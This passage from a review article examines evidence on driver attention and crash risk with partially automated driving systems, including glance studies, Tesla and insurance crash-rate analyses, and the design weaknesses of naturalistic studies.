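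The study is also indirect evidence about BlueCruise, because Autopilot's reminders depended on the wheel. If the same pattern holds, drivers watched by a camera will learn to move their eyes just enough to avoid an alert, as the Autopilot drivers learned to nudge the wheel. In MIT Center for Transportation and Logistics' *NTSB Investigation into Fatal BlueCruise Crashes Highlights Opportunity for Human-Aware Technology* (2026), Gershon calls such responses "check behaviors", meaning brief looks at the road that can prevent an alert without fully restoring the driver's attention.

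The San Antonio driver's last three looks at the road fit that description, but they don't show that he was trying to satisfy the camera. People reading a map while driving look up between glances even without monitoring. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to check whether, as drivers gain experience with a particular camera system, their looks at the road get shorter or their looks away begin ending just before the alert is due.

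The Autopilot data don't show how camera monitoring affects glances, because the cars in that study, which ran software from 2021 and 2022, didn't use the cabin camera to monitor drivers. Drivers could satisfy the system by moving the wheel, without looking up. A Tesla that also checks the driver's eyes through the cabin camera would give drivers a reason to look up more often, though perhaps only for as long as the system required.

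## Do longer glances away from the road mean more crashes when the system is on?

No study has measured this directly. In manual driving, a crash or near-crash is about twice as likely when the driver has looked away for more than two of the last six seconds. Such glances may matter less with a Level 2 system on, because it keeps the car in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead during most of them, but the driver still has to look up in time to respond to anything the system doesn't handle. Studies of crash rates haven't answered the question because they had either too few crashes or no fair comparison.

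### Where the two-second threshold comes from

The threshold comes largely from the 100-Car study, in which Virginia Tech researchers recorded people driving manually in a metropolitan area for a year or more. According to Ergoweb, an ergonomics training site, the data covered 241 drivers and about two million miles, with 68 crashes and 760 near-crashes.

Klauer, Dingus and colleagues (2006), in *The Impact of Driver Inattention on Near-Crash/Crash Risk*, added up the time the driver's eyes were off the road ahead during each event, from five seconds before the conflict began to one second after. They did the same for 5,000 six-second periods of ordinary driving. They excluded events that weren't the driver's fault and those in which another car hit the driver's car from behind.

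They compared the two sets with an odds ratio. To illustrate with invented counts, suppose the driver looked away for more than two seconds in 100 events and didn't look away at all in another 100. Suppose the corresponding numbers of epochs in ordinary driving are 1,000 and 2,190. The odds ratio is then (100 × 2,190) / (100 × 1,000), or 2.19, which is the real result. Because crashes and near-crashes are rare, this ratio means they are roughly 2.2 times as likely when the driver looks away for that long as when the driver doesn't look away at all.

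| Total time looking away in six seconds | All glances away (95% interval) | Without mirrors and side windows (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 s | 1.31 (0.91 to 1.89) | 1.13 (0.67 to 1.92) |
| 0.5 to 1 s | 0.82 (0.60 to 1.13) | 1.12 (0.79 to 1.59) |
| 1 to 1.5 s | 0.92 (0.65 to 1.31) | 1.14 (0.79 to 1.65) |
| 1.5 to 2 s | 1.26 (0.89 to 1.79) | 1.41 (0.98 to 2.04) |
| More than 2 s | 2.19 (1.72 to 2.78) | 2.27 (1.79 to 2.86) |

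The two seconds are the total time looking away from the road, so three glances of 0.8 seconds count the same as one of 2.4 seconds. Most Level 2 studies use a narrower measure, counting single glances of more than two seconds. The Ford driver in San Antonio made no long glance in his last five seconds, but he would still fall in the riskiest group here.

Risk doesn't seem to jump at two seconds. The top group combines everything from just over two seconds to the full six, so it would have the highest odds ratio even if risk rose smoothly. When glances at mirrors and side windows are excluded, the last three odds ratios are 1.14, 1.41 and 2.27, which looks more like a gradual rise than a jump.

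Near-crashes outnumber crashes by eleven to one in these data, so the threshold mostly reflects hard braking and swerving. The researchers combined the two because the cars moved similarly in both. But drivers who crashed had looked away for an average total of nearly two seconds, compared with about one second in near-crashes.

People who look away a lot may also drive badly in other ways. The 2006 analysis partly allowed for this by taking more ordinary epochs from cars that had more events, and none from cars that had no events. *An Analysis of Driver Inattention Using a Case-Crossover Approach On 100-Car Data* uses a stricter method, comparing each driver's events with the same driver's ordinary driving in similar circumstances. It reports an odds ratio of 1.6 (1.3 to 2.0) for looking away for at least two seconds out of six. A later naturalistic study found an odds ratio of about 2 with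 both matched and random epochs. The link therefore seems real, but some of the original odds ratio of 2.2 may reflect when and where people looked away.

Risk also varies with the reason for looking away. Drivers who were checking mirrors or traffic had less than half the usual risk (odds ratio 0.45). The Tesla owners in MIT's study made fewer of these checks with Autopilot on, though they are the only kind of glance away from the road linked to safer driving.

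### Does the threshold apply when the car is steering?

The main reason to expect longer glances to raise crash risk with the system on is that a Level 2 driver is still the last safeguard. At 70 mph a car travels 63 metres in two seconds, whether the driver or the system is steering. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, argues that distraction will raise the risk with partial automation because the system doesn't watch for hazards as a person does and can behave unexpectedly. Drivers may also need longer to respond after they look up because, unlike manual drivers, they have to work out whether the car is about to steer around an obstacle by itself.

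The main reason to doubt that longer glances mean more crashes when the system is on is that the car keeps driving itself during the glance. Many of the events used to set the threshold probably began when a car drifted out of its lane or closed in on a slower vehicle while the driver was looking down, and a Level 2 system usually prevents both.

The disagreement depends on how much the system reduces the number of times a driver has to act to avoid a crash, and how much looking away raises the driver's failure rate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a driver has to act 100 times in a million miles of manual driving and fails once, causing one crash. With the system on, the car handles 70 of those situations but creates ten new ones, for example by following the wrong lane line, so the driver has to act 40 times. If looking away more doubles the driver's failure rate from 1% to 2%, crashes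 fall from 1 to 0.8 per million miles. If it triples the failure rate, they rise to 1.2. The number of crashes stays the same if the failure rate is 2.5 times as high.

Glance studies provide some evidence of how often drivers fail to handle the situations the system leaves to them, but they don't measure how many of those situations arise. That number differs between systems and can change with a software update, so longer glances away from the road could come with either more crashes or fewer.

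The situations the system doesn't handle may also be more dangerous than average. At speeds above 65 mph, for instance, Ford's cruise control doesn't slow for some stationary vehicles, so a driver who doesn't notice one may hit it at full speed. A system could prevent many minor collisions and still leave a few very severe ones, and a simple count of crashes would not show this.

### Eyes on the road, but not noticing

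Looking at the road isn't always enough to prevent a crash or near-crash. In 40% of the crashes, near-crashes and milder incidents in the 100-Car study, the driver had not looked away at all during the six seconds.

Automation may make this worse by changing what drivers expect. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Trent Victor and colleagues (2018) tested drivers of partly automated cars on a test track. Some crashed with their eyes on the threat and their hands on the wheel. The researchers think these drivers saw the object but wrongly expected the car to deal with it. A glance study would record them as attentive, and so would a driver monitoring system that checked both eyes and hands.

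*Bears in our midst* (Mueller, Cicchino and colleagues, 2021) found a milder version of the problem on a public motorway, Interstate 70 in Maryland. The team fixed a large pink teddy bear in a high-visibility jacket to the back of a car. During each participant's hour-long drive, a researcher drove this car past them three times and stayed in view for about 30 seconds. Afterwards, the team asked participants whether they had noticed anything odd about the vehicles ahead, and how many times.

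The 31 participants all drove the same model of Mercedes. Ten were new to Level 2 systems and drove with the system off, ten were new and drove with it on, and 11 were regular users who also drove with it on. Almost all of the regular users remembered the bear. Fewer newcomers did, especially among those who drove with the system on.

Lennox and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that a Level 2 system improves awareness among experienced users. It can't show that, because no experienced users drove with the system off. Experienced users may be more observant drivers anyway, or more at ease in a car with many controls. The comparison between the two groups of newcomers is fairer, and it suggests that the system made them less aware, though each group had only ten people.

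The glance data from the periods when the bear was in view are more striking.

| Share of time looking at | Missed the bear (8 people) | Saw it, wrong count (16) | Saw it all three times (7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the road ahead | 76.5% | 79.6% | 69.7% |
| Edges of the view ahead, side windows and side mirrors | 5.7% | 7.4% | 12.7% |
| Rear-view mirror | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| All of these together | 84.6% | 89.5% | 85.7% |

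People who missed the bear looked away from the road 15% of the time, compared with 14% for people who counted it correctly, a difference too small to be useful. Those who counted correctly looked around more, but the bear passed on the left, so some of their extra sideways glances may have been at the bear. They also looked around more in stretches without the bear, though the difference was smaller.

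The test relied on memory after the drive, so a driver could have reacted safely to the overtaking car and then forgotten the toy on its back. Even so, the result is a reason to consider how widely drivers look around as well as how long they look away.

### Crashes and near-crashes in the government study

The 120 drivers who borrowed cars for Russell and colleagues' study had 66 near-crashes and five crashes, none of which caused injury or visible damage. They had 0.18 crashes and near-crashes per 1,000 miles with both steering and speed automated, 0.22 with only one automated, and 0.16 when driving above 40 mph with neither automated. The differences weren't statistically significant.

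These rates are based on very few events. The borrowers drove 70,384 miles with both features on, so a rate of 0.18 per 1,000 miles means about 13 events. If such events occur at random, a count of 13 is compatible with a true rate between about 0.10 and 0.32. The study would probably not have detected a change even if the system had cut the rate by a third or doubled it.

The study is also a weak test of longer glances, because these borrowers didn't clearly look away for longer with the system on. Even if their near-crash rate had been the same in all three conditions, we would have learned little about Tesla owners, who do look away for longer.

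None of the cars' alerts coincided with a crash or near-crash, which is unsurprising for alerts that were mostly about hands on the wheel.

### Comparing cars with and without the systems

Insurance records contain many more crashes. The Highway Loss Data Institute, the sister organisation of IIHS, compared claims for cars of the same make with different equipment (IIHS, 2024). Nissan Rogues with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property. Adding adaptive cruise control or Nissan's Level 2 system, ProPILOT Assist, brought no further reduction. For BMWs, the reduction was 13% with warning and braking, and 25% with adaptive cruise control as well. The Level 2 system again brought no significant further reduction.

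Insurance claims are an imprecise measure because they don't show the type of road or whether the system was on. Many are for low-speed collisions that no motorway system could prevent. Even the apparent benefit of cruise control in the BMWs is doubtful, since Cicchino found that the cars with it also had better emergency braking.

Cicchino used police reports from 17 US states to count rear-end and lane-departure crashes on motorways, the two kinds that a Level 2 system might prevent. She repeated the analysis on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers seldom use these systems. If the system itself was preventing crashes, the benefit should appear on motorways and mostly disappear on the slower roads.

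| Crash rate with the Level 2 system, compared with crash avoidance features alone | Motorways (95% interval) | Roads up to 35 mph (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan, rear-end | 26% lower (45% lower to no change) | 43% lower (20 to 59% lower) |
| Nissan, lane departure | 25% lower (44% lower to no change) | 31% lower (7 to 49% lower) |
| BMW, lane departure | 11% lower (32% lower to 17% higher) | No significant difference |

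The Nissans with ProPILOT Assist had fewer crashes on both kinds of road, so something other than the system probably explains at least part of the gap. Headlights may be one reason, because Rogues with the system were more likely to have the better ones and the difference in lane departures was largest in the dark. Owners who chose the optional system may also have been more careful drivers. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, concluded that partial automation is "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats".

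However, Cicchino's evidence doesn't rule out a benefit, because she knew how far the cars had travelled but not on which roads. If people who buy ProPILOT Assist drive more on motorways, her method makes the cars look worse on motorways than they are, and better on slow roads. A real benefit on motorways could then produce much the same pattern.

Cicchino's results don't rule out harm either. In one field test, Volvo drivers used Pilot Assist for only 8 to 20% of their motorway miles, depending on the version. If BMW owners used their system for 15% of theirs, and it doubled the risk of leaving the lane during those miles, their total rate would rise by 15%, which is within the BMW interval. The results therefore can't show whether drivers who look away for longer with the system on crash more often.

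Researchers now use much larger samples. MITRE's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) covers five features on cars from model years 2015 to 2023. UMTRI (2026), at the University of Michigan, describes its eighth study of driver assistance with General Motors, which listed the equipment on about 12 million vehicles for the study. Samples of that size should help with small counts, but equipment lists don't record whether a system was on at the moment of a crash or where the driver was looking.

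### What Tesla's crash rates show

Tesla publishes crash rates with and without Autopilot on. It includes only crashes in which an airbag or another active restraint deployed, and counts a crash under Autopilot if the system was on within five seconds of the impact. In its original figures for mid-2018 to early 2021, the rate with Autopilot was 43% lower than the rate for manual driving with safety features such as automatic emergency braking active.

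Drivers use Autopilot mainly on motorways, where crashes are less frequent anyway. Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, adjusted for this in three steps:

1. MIT's instrumented Teslas provided the mix of roads. About 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with limits of 55 mph or more, compared with 30% of manual miles.
2. A large naturalistic study of ordinary cars provided the difference in risk. Drivers crashed 2.01 times as often per mile off the motorway as on it.
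3. Together these give a motorway rate for each kind of driving. If manual drivers crash *f* times per 100 million motorway miles, their overall rate is 0.30 × *f* + 0.70 × 2.01 × *f*, or 1.71 × *f*. For Autopilot the same sum is 1.07 × *f*.

In the first quarter of 2021, Tesla reported 48.8 crashes per 100 million miles for manual driving and 23.9 for Autopilot, which is 51% lower. Dividing these rates by 1.71 and 1.07 respectively gives motorway rates of 28.6 and 22.3, which reduces the difference to 22%. Over all eleven quarters, the same adjustment reduces the average difference from 43% to 10%, and Autopilot's adjusted crash rate is slightly higher than the manual rate in two quarters.

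The remaining 10% could easily have other causes. Goodall points out that drivers often switch Autopilot off to change lanes or leave the motorway, when driving is riskier, and that some features don't work in rain or snow. The data on road mix also come from only 25 Teslas, mostly around Boston.

Tesla revised its past crash rates in January 2023. In *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates*, Goodall (2023) found that the Autopilot rates changed little, but the new rate for all manual driving was much higher than the old rate for manual driving with safety features active. Applying the same motorway adjustment to both versions shows how much the revision affects the comparison between Autopilot and manual driving.

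| Average for the same eleven quarters, crashes per 100 million miles | Autopilot | Manual | Autopilot lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures, safety features active | 27.6 | 48.7 | 43% |
| The same, adjusted to motorways | 25.8 | 28.5 | 10% |
| Revised figures | 27.0 | 71.3 | 62% |
| The same, adjusted to motorways | 25.2 | 41.8 | 40% |

The revised manual rate is close to Tesla's old rate for driving *without* active safety features (69.7). This is odd because Teslas turn on automatic emergency braking at the start of every drive, and few drivers of any make of car turn such systems off. Goodall considered several explanations, including missing data and a different way of classifying crashes, but couldn't confirm any of them from Tesla's published data. Until someone can, the estimated benefit of Autopilot on motorways depends mostly on which version of Tesla's manual rate one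 uses.

In January 2017 the US road safety regulator announced that Tesla crashes in which airbags deployed had fallen by almost 40% after Tesla installed Autosteer. *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim* re-examined the regulator's data, obtained through a lawsuit, and found the conclusion unsound because of how the regulator had handled mileage.

### The argument that glance studies are a poor proxy

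Lennox and colleagues, who work for the consultancy Exponent, think researchers rely too much on glances. In their 2024 review, the glance studies disagree with one another, while every statistically significant result in the crash studies favours Level 2 systems. They conclude that drivers' behaviour may change but that there is no sign of a rise in overall crash risk. A measure of behaviour is useful for predicting crashes only if it rises and falls with them, and they think glance measures have not done so.

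This argument is partly right. Glances are a proxy, and the San Antonio crash and the teddy bear both show that a driver can score well on glance measures and still miss what is on the road. A system that keeps a longer gap to the car in front could also more than offset some extra looking away. The reviewers also acknowledge the limits of their own case, noting that a comparison of Super Cruise on and off had only eight relevant crashes.

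The crash evidence is weaker than their summary suggests, however. They count BMW's Level 2 system among three that significantly reduced insurance claims, but they were comparing equipped cars with cars that had no Level 2 technology. The more detailed breakdown links the BMW reduction to emergency braking and perhaps cruise control, with no significant added benefit from the Level 2 system.

Their other main evidence is a new analysis of Tesla's rates, using Goodall's method. It found that Autopilot's crash rate on motorways is significantly lower than the manual rate (p = 0.027), and that the gap widens over time. But they used the revised figures, which increase the gap from about 10% to about 40%. The manual rate may be too high, and a low p-value doesn't rule that out.

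A lower crash rate also wouldn't show that looking away is harmless. If automation prevented ten crashes and longer glances caused three, a crash study would show only the net reduction of seven. To detect the three, researchers would have to compare drivers who look away a lot with drivers who don't, all with the system on. None of the crash studies in the review does this.

Cicchino and Lennox et al. draw opposite conclusions from overlapping evidence, partly because they require proof of different things. Cicchino wants proof of a benefit before anyone calls the system a safety feature, while Lennox et al. want proof of harm before anyone treats glances away from the road as a warning sign. The crash data are too limited to prove either benefit or harm.

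### What investigations of fatal Autopilot crashes add

The NTSB has investigated fatal crashes near Williston, Florida (2016), in Mountain View, California (2018), and in Delray Beach, Florida (2019), in which Autopilot was on. In the two Florida crashes the cars hit semitrailers, and in Mountain View the car hit a crash attenuator, a cushion placed before the end of a barrier. Mueller, Cicchino and colleagues cite all three as crashes to which distraction or improper use of the system contributed.

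Such crashes are direct evidence of hazards that neither the car nor the driver dealt with, which glance studies of ordinary driving almost never capture. They show that inattentive supervision is a real concern. They also identify hazards the system failed to handle, which helps in estimating how much the car leaves to the driver.

Crash investigations can't show how much looking away raises the risk. To judge that, Klauer and colleagues needed 5,000 epochs of ordinary driving to compare with the behaviour of drivers who crashed. The Autopilot owners MIT studied looked away from the road 36% of the time shortly before switching the system off. If drivers looked away that often throughout their trips, and it had no effect on crashes, investigators would still find that the driver was looking away at a given moment before the crash in more than a third of cases. Autopilot in those years also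 left no record of glances like the one from Ford's camera.

The investigations don't give a crash rate either, because the NTSB chooses which crashes to examine and has no count of the Autopilot miles driven without a crash. The crash reports that the US regulator has required from manufacturers since 2021 have a similar gap, since manufacturers don't have to report how many miles people drove with each system. Teslas accounted for 273 crashes in the first batch, or 69.6% of those involving driver assistance, according to Streetsblog's *Fed AV crash report underscores how little we know about robocar safety* (2022). Without the mileage, we can't tell from that figure whether Autopilot is more dangerous than other systems.

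In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) calculated a crash rate by combining the same federal reports with mileage from Waymo, whose driverless taxis have nobody supervising them. They found that the taxis had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. Only 22% of the reported crashes involving such highly automated cars were, or might have been, serious enough for a person to have told the police, so comparing raw counts would have been badly wrong.

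## What can these data not show?

In most on-road glance studies, drivers decide when to switch the system on, so the data can't cleanly separate the system's effect on glances from the effect of easier driving conditions. Many of the studies also had at most a few dozen volunteers, and several cover only the seconds around a switch-off or an alert, in cars that have since changed. These limits make it harder to say why drivers looked where they did and whether other drivers would do the same, but they mostly don't cast doubt on the camera records of where drivers looked.

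### Drivers save the system for easy driving

Suppose, with invented numbers, that drivers look away from the road 30% of the time in light traffic and 15% in dense traffic, whether the system is on or off. The system then has no effect on where they look, but they mostly switch it on when traffic is light.

| | Driving in light traffic | Driving in dense traffic | Eyes-off-road share |
|---|---|---|---|
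| System on | 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 15 = 27% |
| System off | 40% | 60% | 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 15 = 21% |

In the totals, drivers look away six percentage points more with the system on, entirely because the traffic differs. A false gap of this kind equals the difference in traffic mix multiplied by the difference in looking away between the two kinds of traffic, here 0.4 × 15 = 6 points.

The owners in Dunn and colleagues' analysis looked away 20.3% of the time with the system on and 13.0% with it available but inactive, a gap of 7.3 percentage points. If light and dense traffic affected them as in the example, their choice of when to use the system could explain this gap only if the proportion of driving in light traffic differed by nearly 50 percentage points between the two conditions.

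Russell and colleagues found that their borrowers were much less selective about when they used the features. The odds of having the features on were 18% lower in restricted traffic than in free-flowing traffic, and 47% lower in rain than in clear weather. If it rained during 20% of manual driving, that difference in odds would mean rain during about 12% of automated driving. Even if drivers looked away 15 percentage points less in rain, this would create a gap of only 1.2 points between automated and manual driving. Traffic and weather therefore probably explain only a small part of the owners' result, unless owners are much more selective than borrowers.

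Other differences are harder to dismiss, such as trip length. Drivers in the same field test had at least one feature on in 85% of epochs from the longest trips, which averaged two hours and 40 minutes, and in 71% from the shortest, which averaged 33 minutes. They also did something besides driving in 78% of epochs on the longest trips and 61% on the shortest, mainly because they talked to passengers more. Russell's team didn't adjust its comparison of secondary tasks for trip length. That should have made the system look worse than it was, but they still found slightly fewer tasks with it on. In another study, the same omission could make the system appear to cause conversations that happen on any long trip.

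#### Matching, comparing drivers with themselves, and adjusting

When researchers match epochs, they compare driving in light traffic with the system on only to driving in light traffic with it off. In the example, both shares are then 30%, and the false gap disappears. Wang and Zhou (2026) used a similar method in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* to study moments when a car was closing on the vehicle ahead. They compared moments when the driver took over with moments from the same drives, at similar starting speeds, when the system stayed on.

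If a driver always uses the system on empty motorways, researchers have no manual driving in those conditions to match with the assisted driving. They therefore can't measure the system's effect in the conditions where that driver uses it most.

Comparing each driver with the system on and off removes lasting differences between people, such as a habit of checking the phone, but it doesn't remove differences in traffic between the two conditions. If every driver in the example follows the same pattern, each will still look away 27% of the time with the system on and 21% with it off.

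Statistical adjustment estimates the difference within each kind of traffic and then gives both conditions the same traffic mix. If light traffic makes up 60% of that mix, both shares come to 24%. This method can only account for what was recorded. A coder can label traffic as light or dense, but can't see that the driver has a message waiting or expects to leave at the next exit. Either could affect both the decision to use the system and where the driver looks.

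### Thousands of epochs, but few people

Epochs from one driver resemble one another, so a hundred of them contain less information than one epoch from each of a hundred drivers. The *design effect* measures the loss:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the number of epochs per driver, and ρ measures how alike one driver's epochs are, from 0 (no more alike than epochs from different drivers) to 1 (identical). Dividing the total number of epochs by the design effect gives the number of independent epochs that would be equally informative.

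Mueller and colleagues had usable glance data for 2,557 first-stage reminders from 14 drivers, or about 183 each. They don't report ρ, the share of the variation that comes from lasting differences between drivers. If it is as low as 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 182 × 0.05, or about 10, and the 2,557 reminders provide about as much information as 250 independent ones.

The formula assumes that every driver contributes the same number of epochs, but a few drivers received far more reminders than the rest. If the usable epochs were spread as unevenly as the reminders, the design effect would be about 26, and the 2,557 epochs would provide about as much information as 100 independent ones.

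Mueller's team estimated that drivers looked at the road 77% of the time before a reminder, with a 95% interval of 76 to 78%. Treating all the epochs as independent would give an interval about that narrow. A design effect of 26 would make it five times as wide, or roughly 72 to 82%.

These data are more reliable for showing how each driver's glances changed than for showing how much drivers look at the road in general. Drivers looked at the road less during a reminder than before it, and because their usual habits affect both figures, those habits have less influence on the difference. The comparison still depends on whether all drivers changed by similar amounts, which the study's statistical models assumed. Researchers can test that assumption by letting the change vary between drivers, or by repeating the analysis with one driver left out at a time.

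More footage of the same people doesn't solve the problem. As *m* grows, the equivalent number of independent epochs approaches a limit, the number of drivers divided by ρ, which is 280 for 14 drivers. Russell and colleagues had half as many epochs with both features on (1,295), but from 120 drivers. With the same ρ, those epochs are equivalent to about 870 independent ones.

High mileage can therefore make a study seem larger than it is. *Operational Evaluation of a Pre-Production L2 System HMI* (2025) covers 354,768 miles with a Level 2 system on, more than any of the glance studies, but only 27 people drove them. *Modeling Driver-Automation Interaction using A Naturalistic Multimodal Driving Dataset* draws on three years of driving by two people. It found that speed and surrounding vehicles had little influence on whether they used Autopilot, whereas the 120 borrowers were less likely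 to use their systems in restricted traffic. Two drivers are too few to tell whether this difference comes from the car or the people. Long records are better for showing how one person's habits develop.

### Epochs chosen because something happened

A driver who is about to switch the system off isn't driving typically. Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 clips of drivers taking over from driver assistance, each covering the ten seconds before and after the recorded switch-off. They kept only 6,206 for their main analysis. In the rest, the driver soon turned, changed lanes on purpose or stopped at a light or sign, or the reviewers couldn't tell what was happening on the road. Even among the takeovers they kept, drivers who braked or steered had started before the system disengaged in 65.6% of cases.

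The MIT glance data on Tesla owners come from moments when drivers took over from Autopilot. Excluding the planned manoeuvres, as Wang and Zhou did, would probably remove many of the extra mirror checks from the before-and-after comparison. The data would still leave out the long stretches in which drivers had no reason to take over, and any moment when they should have taken over but didn't.

Epochs around attention reminders have a different bias, because the car issues the reminders based on steering force, not on where the driver is looking. If the carmaker changes this rule, the sample changes even if everyone drives as before.

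Random epochs avoid both problems, but their length affects some results. Russell and colleagues saw secondary tasks in 62% of their 15-second epochs. When they looked at only six seconds of each, the figure fell to 53%, close to the 52% in an earlier study of ordinary cars that used six-second epochs. A longer epoch is more likely to include a task. Shares of time don't have this problem, which is another reason to prefer them when comparing studies.

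### Careful volunteers who know about the camera

The borrowers around Washington were probably safer drivers than average. The university had leased the cars, which made them state vehicles, so participants had to meet the same requirements as state employees. The researchers turned away anyone who had had a licence suspension in the past seven years, or who in the past three years had had more than two driving convictions or an at-fault crash that injured someone. Cooper and colleagues also excluded people with a recent at-fault crash. All 29 of the Boston drivers who borrowed Volvos from Reagan and colleagues had at least some college education, and 17 had done graduate work.

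People who allow a camera in their car may look away from the road less than average both with and without the system, so the measured shares of time spent looking away are probably too low. It is less clear how this affects the difference between driving with and without the system. Careful drivers might keep watching the road when the car steers, or they might change more than others because they have fewer bad habits at the start. Researchers can weight their results to match the ages and sexes of all drivers, but this corrects only for age and sex, and no weighting can make up for the absence of people who would never allow a camera in their car.

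Cameras may also make the volunteers behave better, perhaps throughout the first week, when Cooper's drivers in Utah hardly texted. If the cameras halved how much everyone looked away, true shares of 20% and 12% would be recorded as 10% and 6%, and the gap would shrink from eight points to four. Discarding the first week would help with drivers who soon forget the camera, but not with those who remember it each time they reach for the phone.

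An observer in the car can make drivers look away from the road more or less than they otherwise would. In *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*, Volvo employees rode with a test leader and a second driver, and were told that the second driver was there as a safety precaution. The paper suggests that some of their long glances away from the road may have happened because this made them feel safe.

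Drivers in the Utah project's test drives seemed more attentive with the system on, but this result came from a task in which they responded to a repeated signal, according to the AAA Foundation (2023). The task itself may have made them concentrate.

### Software that changes during the study, and cars that change after it

The Model 3s that Mueller's 14 drivers borrowed ran 12 versions of Tesla's software during the study. The researchers listed the versions but didn't examine whether the updates affected behaviour, and they had little chance of finding out with roughly one driver per version. If people who drove in spring 2022 triggered more reminders than people who drove a year earlier, the cause could be the software or differences between the drivers.

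Carmakers don't always say what an update does. The dealer's paperwork for the Volvos barely described the changes, and a researcher learned only by driving the cars that the steering assistance now cut out less often. Other things also changed during those years. Massachusetts was moving towards a ban on handheld phones, and Reagan and colleagues suggest that news coverage may have affected how the later drivers used theirs. Recording the software version for every trip helps, but to isolate an update's effect, researchers need some drivers to use the old version while others use the new one.

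Most of the cars in the glance studies date from 2015 to 2020. Russell's team warned in 2018 that every model they had tested had already changed. Steering has improved since then, which may give drivers less reason to look up. Many newer systems check the driver's eyes, which gives drivers more reason to look up, and UN Regulation No. 171 now requires such checks in newly approved systems. Some systems also work on city streets, where a long glance away from the road is riskier, as drivers may realize. Some of these changes could make drivers watch the road more and others less, so we can't tell whether the older figures are too high or too low for a car on sale today.

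The 2025 evaluation of a pre-production system is closer to current technology. Its 27 drivers, aged 21 to 75, used a car with driver monitoring for 14 months and were highly responsive to its attention reminders. This is encouraging, but drivers can respond promptly to every reminder and still look away a good deal between them.

### Who can check the footage?

Video that shows where drivers are looking also identifies them, so research groups can't simply publish it. Outsiders therefore can't recode the glances under a different definition of "off-road" or judge the frames in which the eyes were hard to see, and have to rely on the totals each group chose to report.

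Wang and Zhou have released a public dataset with 364 drivers and 99 vehicle models, many more people than most of the glance studies followed. Each clip includes the car's speed, the driver's steering and pedal use, the state of the system, and video of the road, but the published list of contents doesn't mention video of the driver. Researchers can therefore use the clips to study how people brake when they take over, but not whether they were looking at the road beforehand. Many of the drives come from users of openpilot, an open-source driver assistance system that people add to their own cars, so these drivers are unlikely to be typical.

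Cooper's team says that anyone can request its data from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, but those data include no coded glances. Carmakers can collect gaze data from far more cars than any university can, and they decide what outsiders see. For privacy reasons, Ebel and colleagues couldn't tell one Mercedes driver from another. A random number in place of each name would have let them account for the similarity among one driver's glances. Research groups could also release frame-by-frame glance codes labeled with random numbers, without showing anyone's face.

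### What a randomised or staggered study could add

The best way to address self-selection is to randomly assign when drivers may use the system. Cooper and colleagues did this by randomly choosing days on which participants drove without automation. To their knowledge, no earlier study had done so, and no on-road glance study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated it.

The result depends on which parts of such days researchers compare. In the invented traffic example, suppose drivers use the system for half of their driving on days when they are allowed to. On those days, 60% of their driving is in light traffic, and they look away 24% of the time. On days without the system, they meet the same traffic and also look away 24% of the time. Comparing whole days therefore correctly shows that the system has no effect. Comparing only the stretches with the system on (27%) with the days without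 it (24%) still leaves half of the false gap.

Cooper's team made the second kind of comparison. A whole-day comparison would avoid the false gap but understate any real effect, because drivers don't use the system all day. Researchers can correct for this by dividing the difference by the proportion of driving with the system on. If drivers looked away six percentage points more on days when they could use the system, and had it on for 75% of their driving on those days, the effect while it was on would be eight points. This assumes that being allowed to use the system doesn't change how they drive when it is off.

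Drivers also have to follow the instructions. In Utah, 26 of the 317 videos from days when drivers were told not to use automation showed them using it anyway, apparently by mistake, and the researchers excluded those videos. In a whole-day comparison it would be safer to keep them, because drivers who forget the rule may differ from those who remember it, and excluding the videos undoes some of the balance created by random assignment.

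A staggered study could also separate getting used to the system from getting used to the car, which month-long loans can't do. Researchers might lend everyone the same model for 12 weeks and randomly choose half of the drivers to have the Level 2 system from the first day, while the others get it after six weeks. For the first six weeks, both groups would be equally familiar with the car and the cameras, but only one would have the system. After that, both would have it, but one would have six more weeks of practice. If the more experienced group then looked away from the road more over whole trips, unfamiliar menus and new cameras could not explain it. The carmaker could switch the system on remotely so that drivers wouldn't have to remember the schedule.
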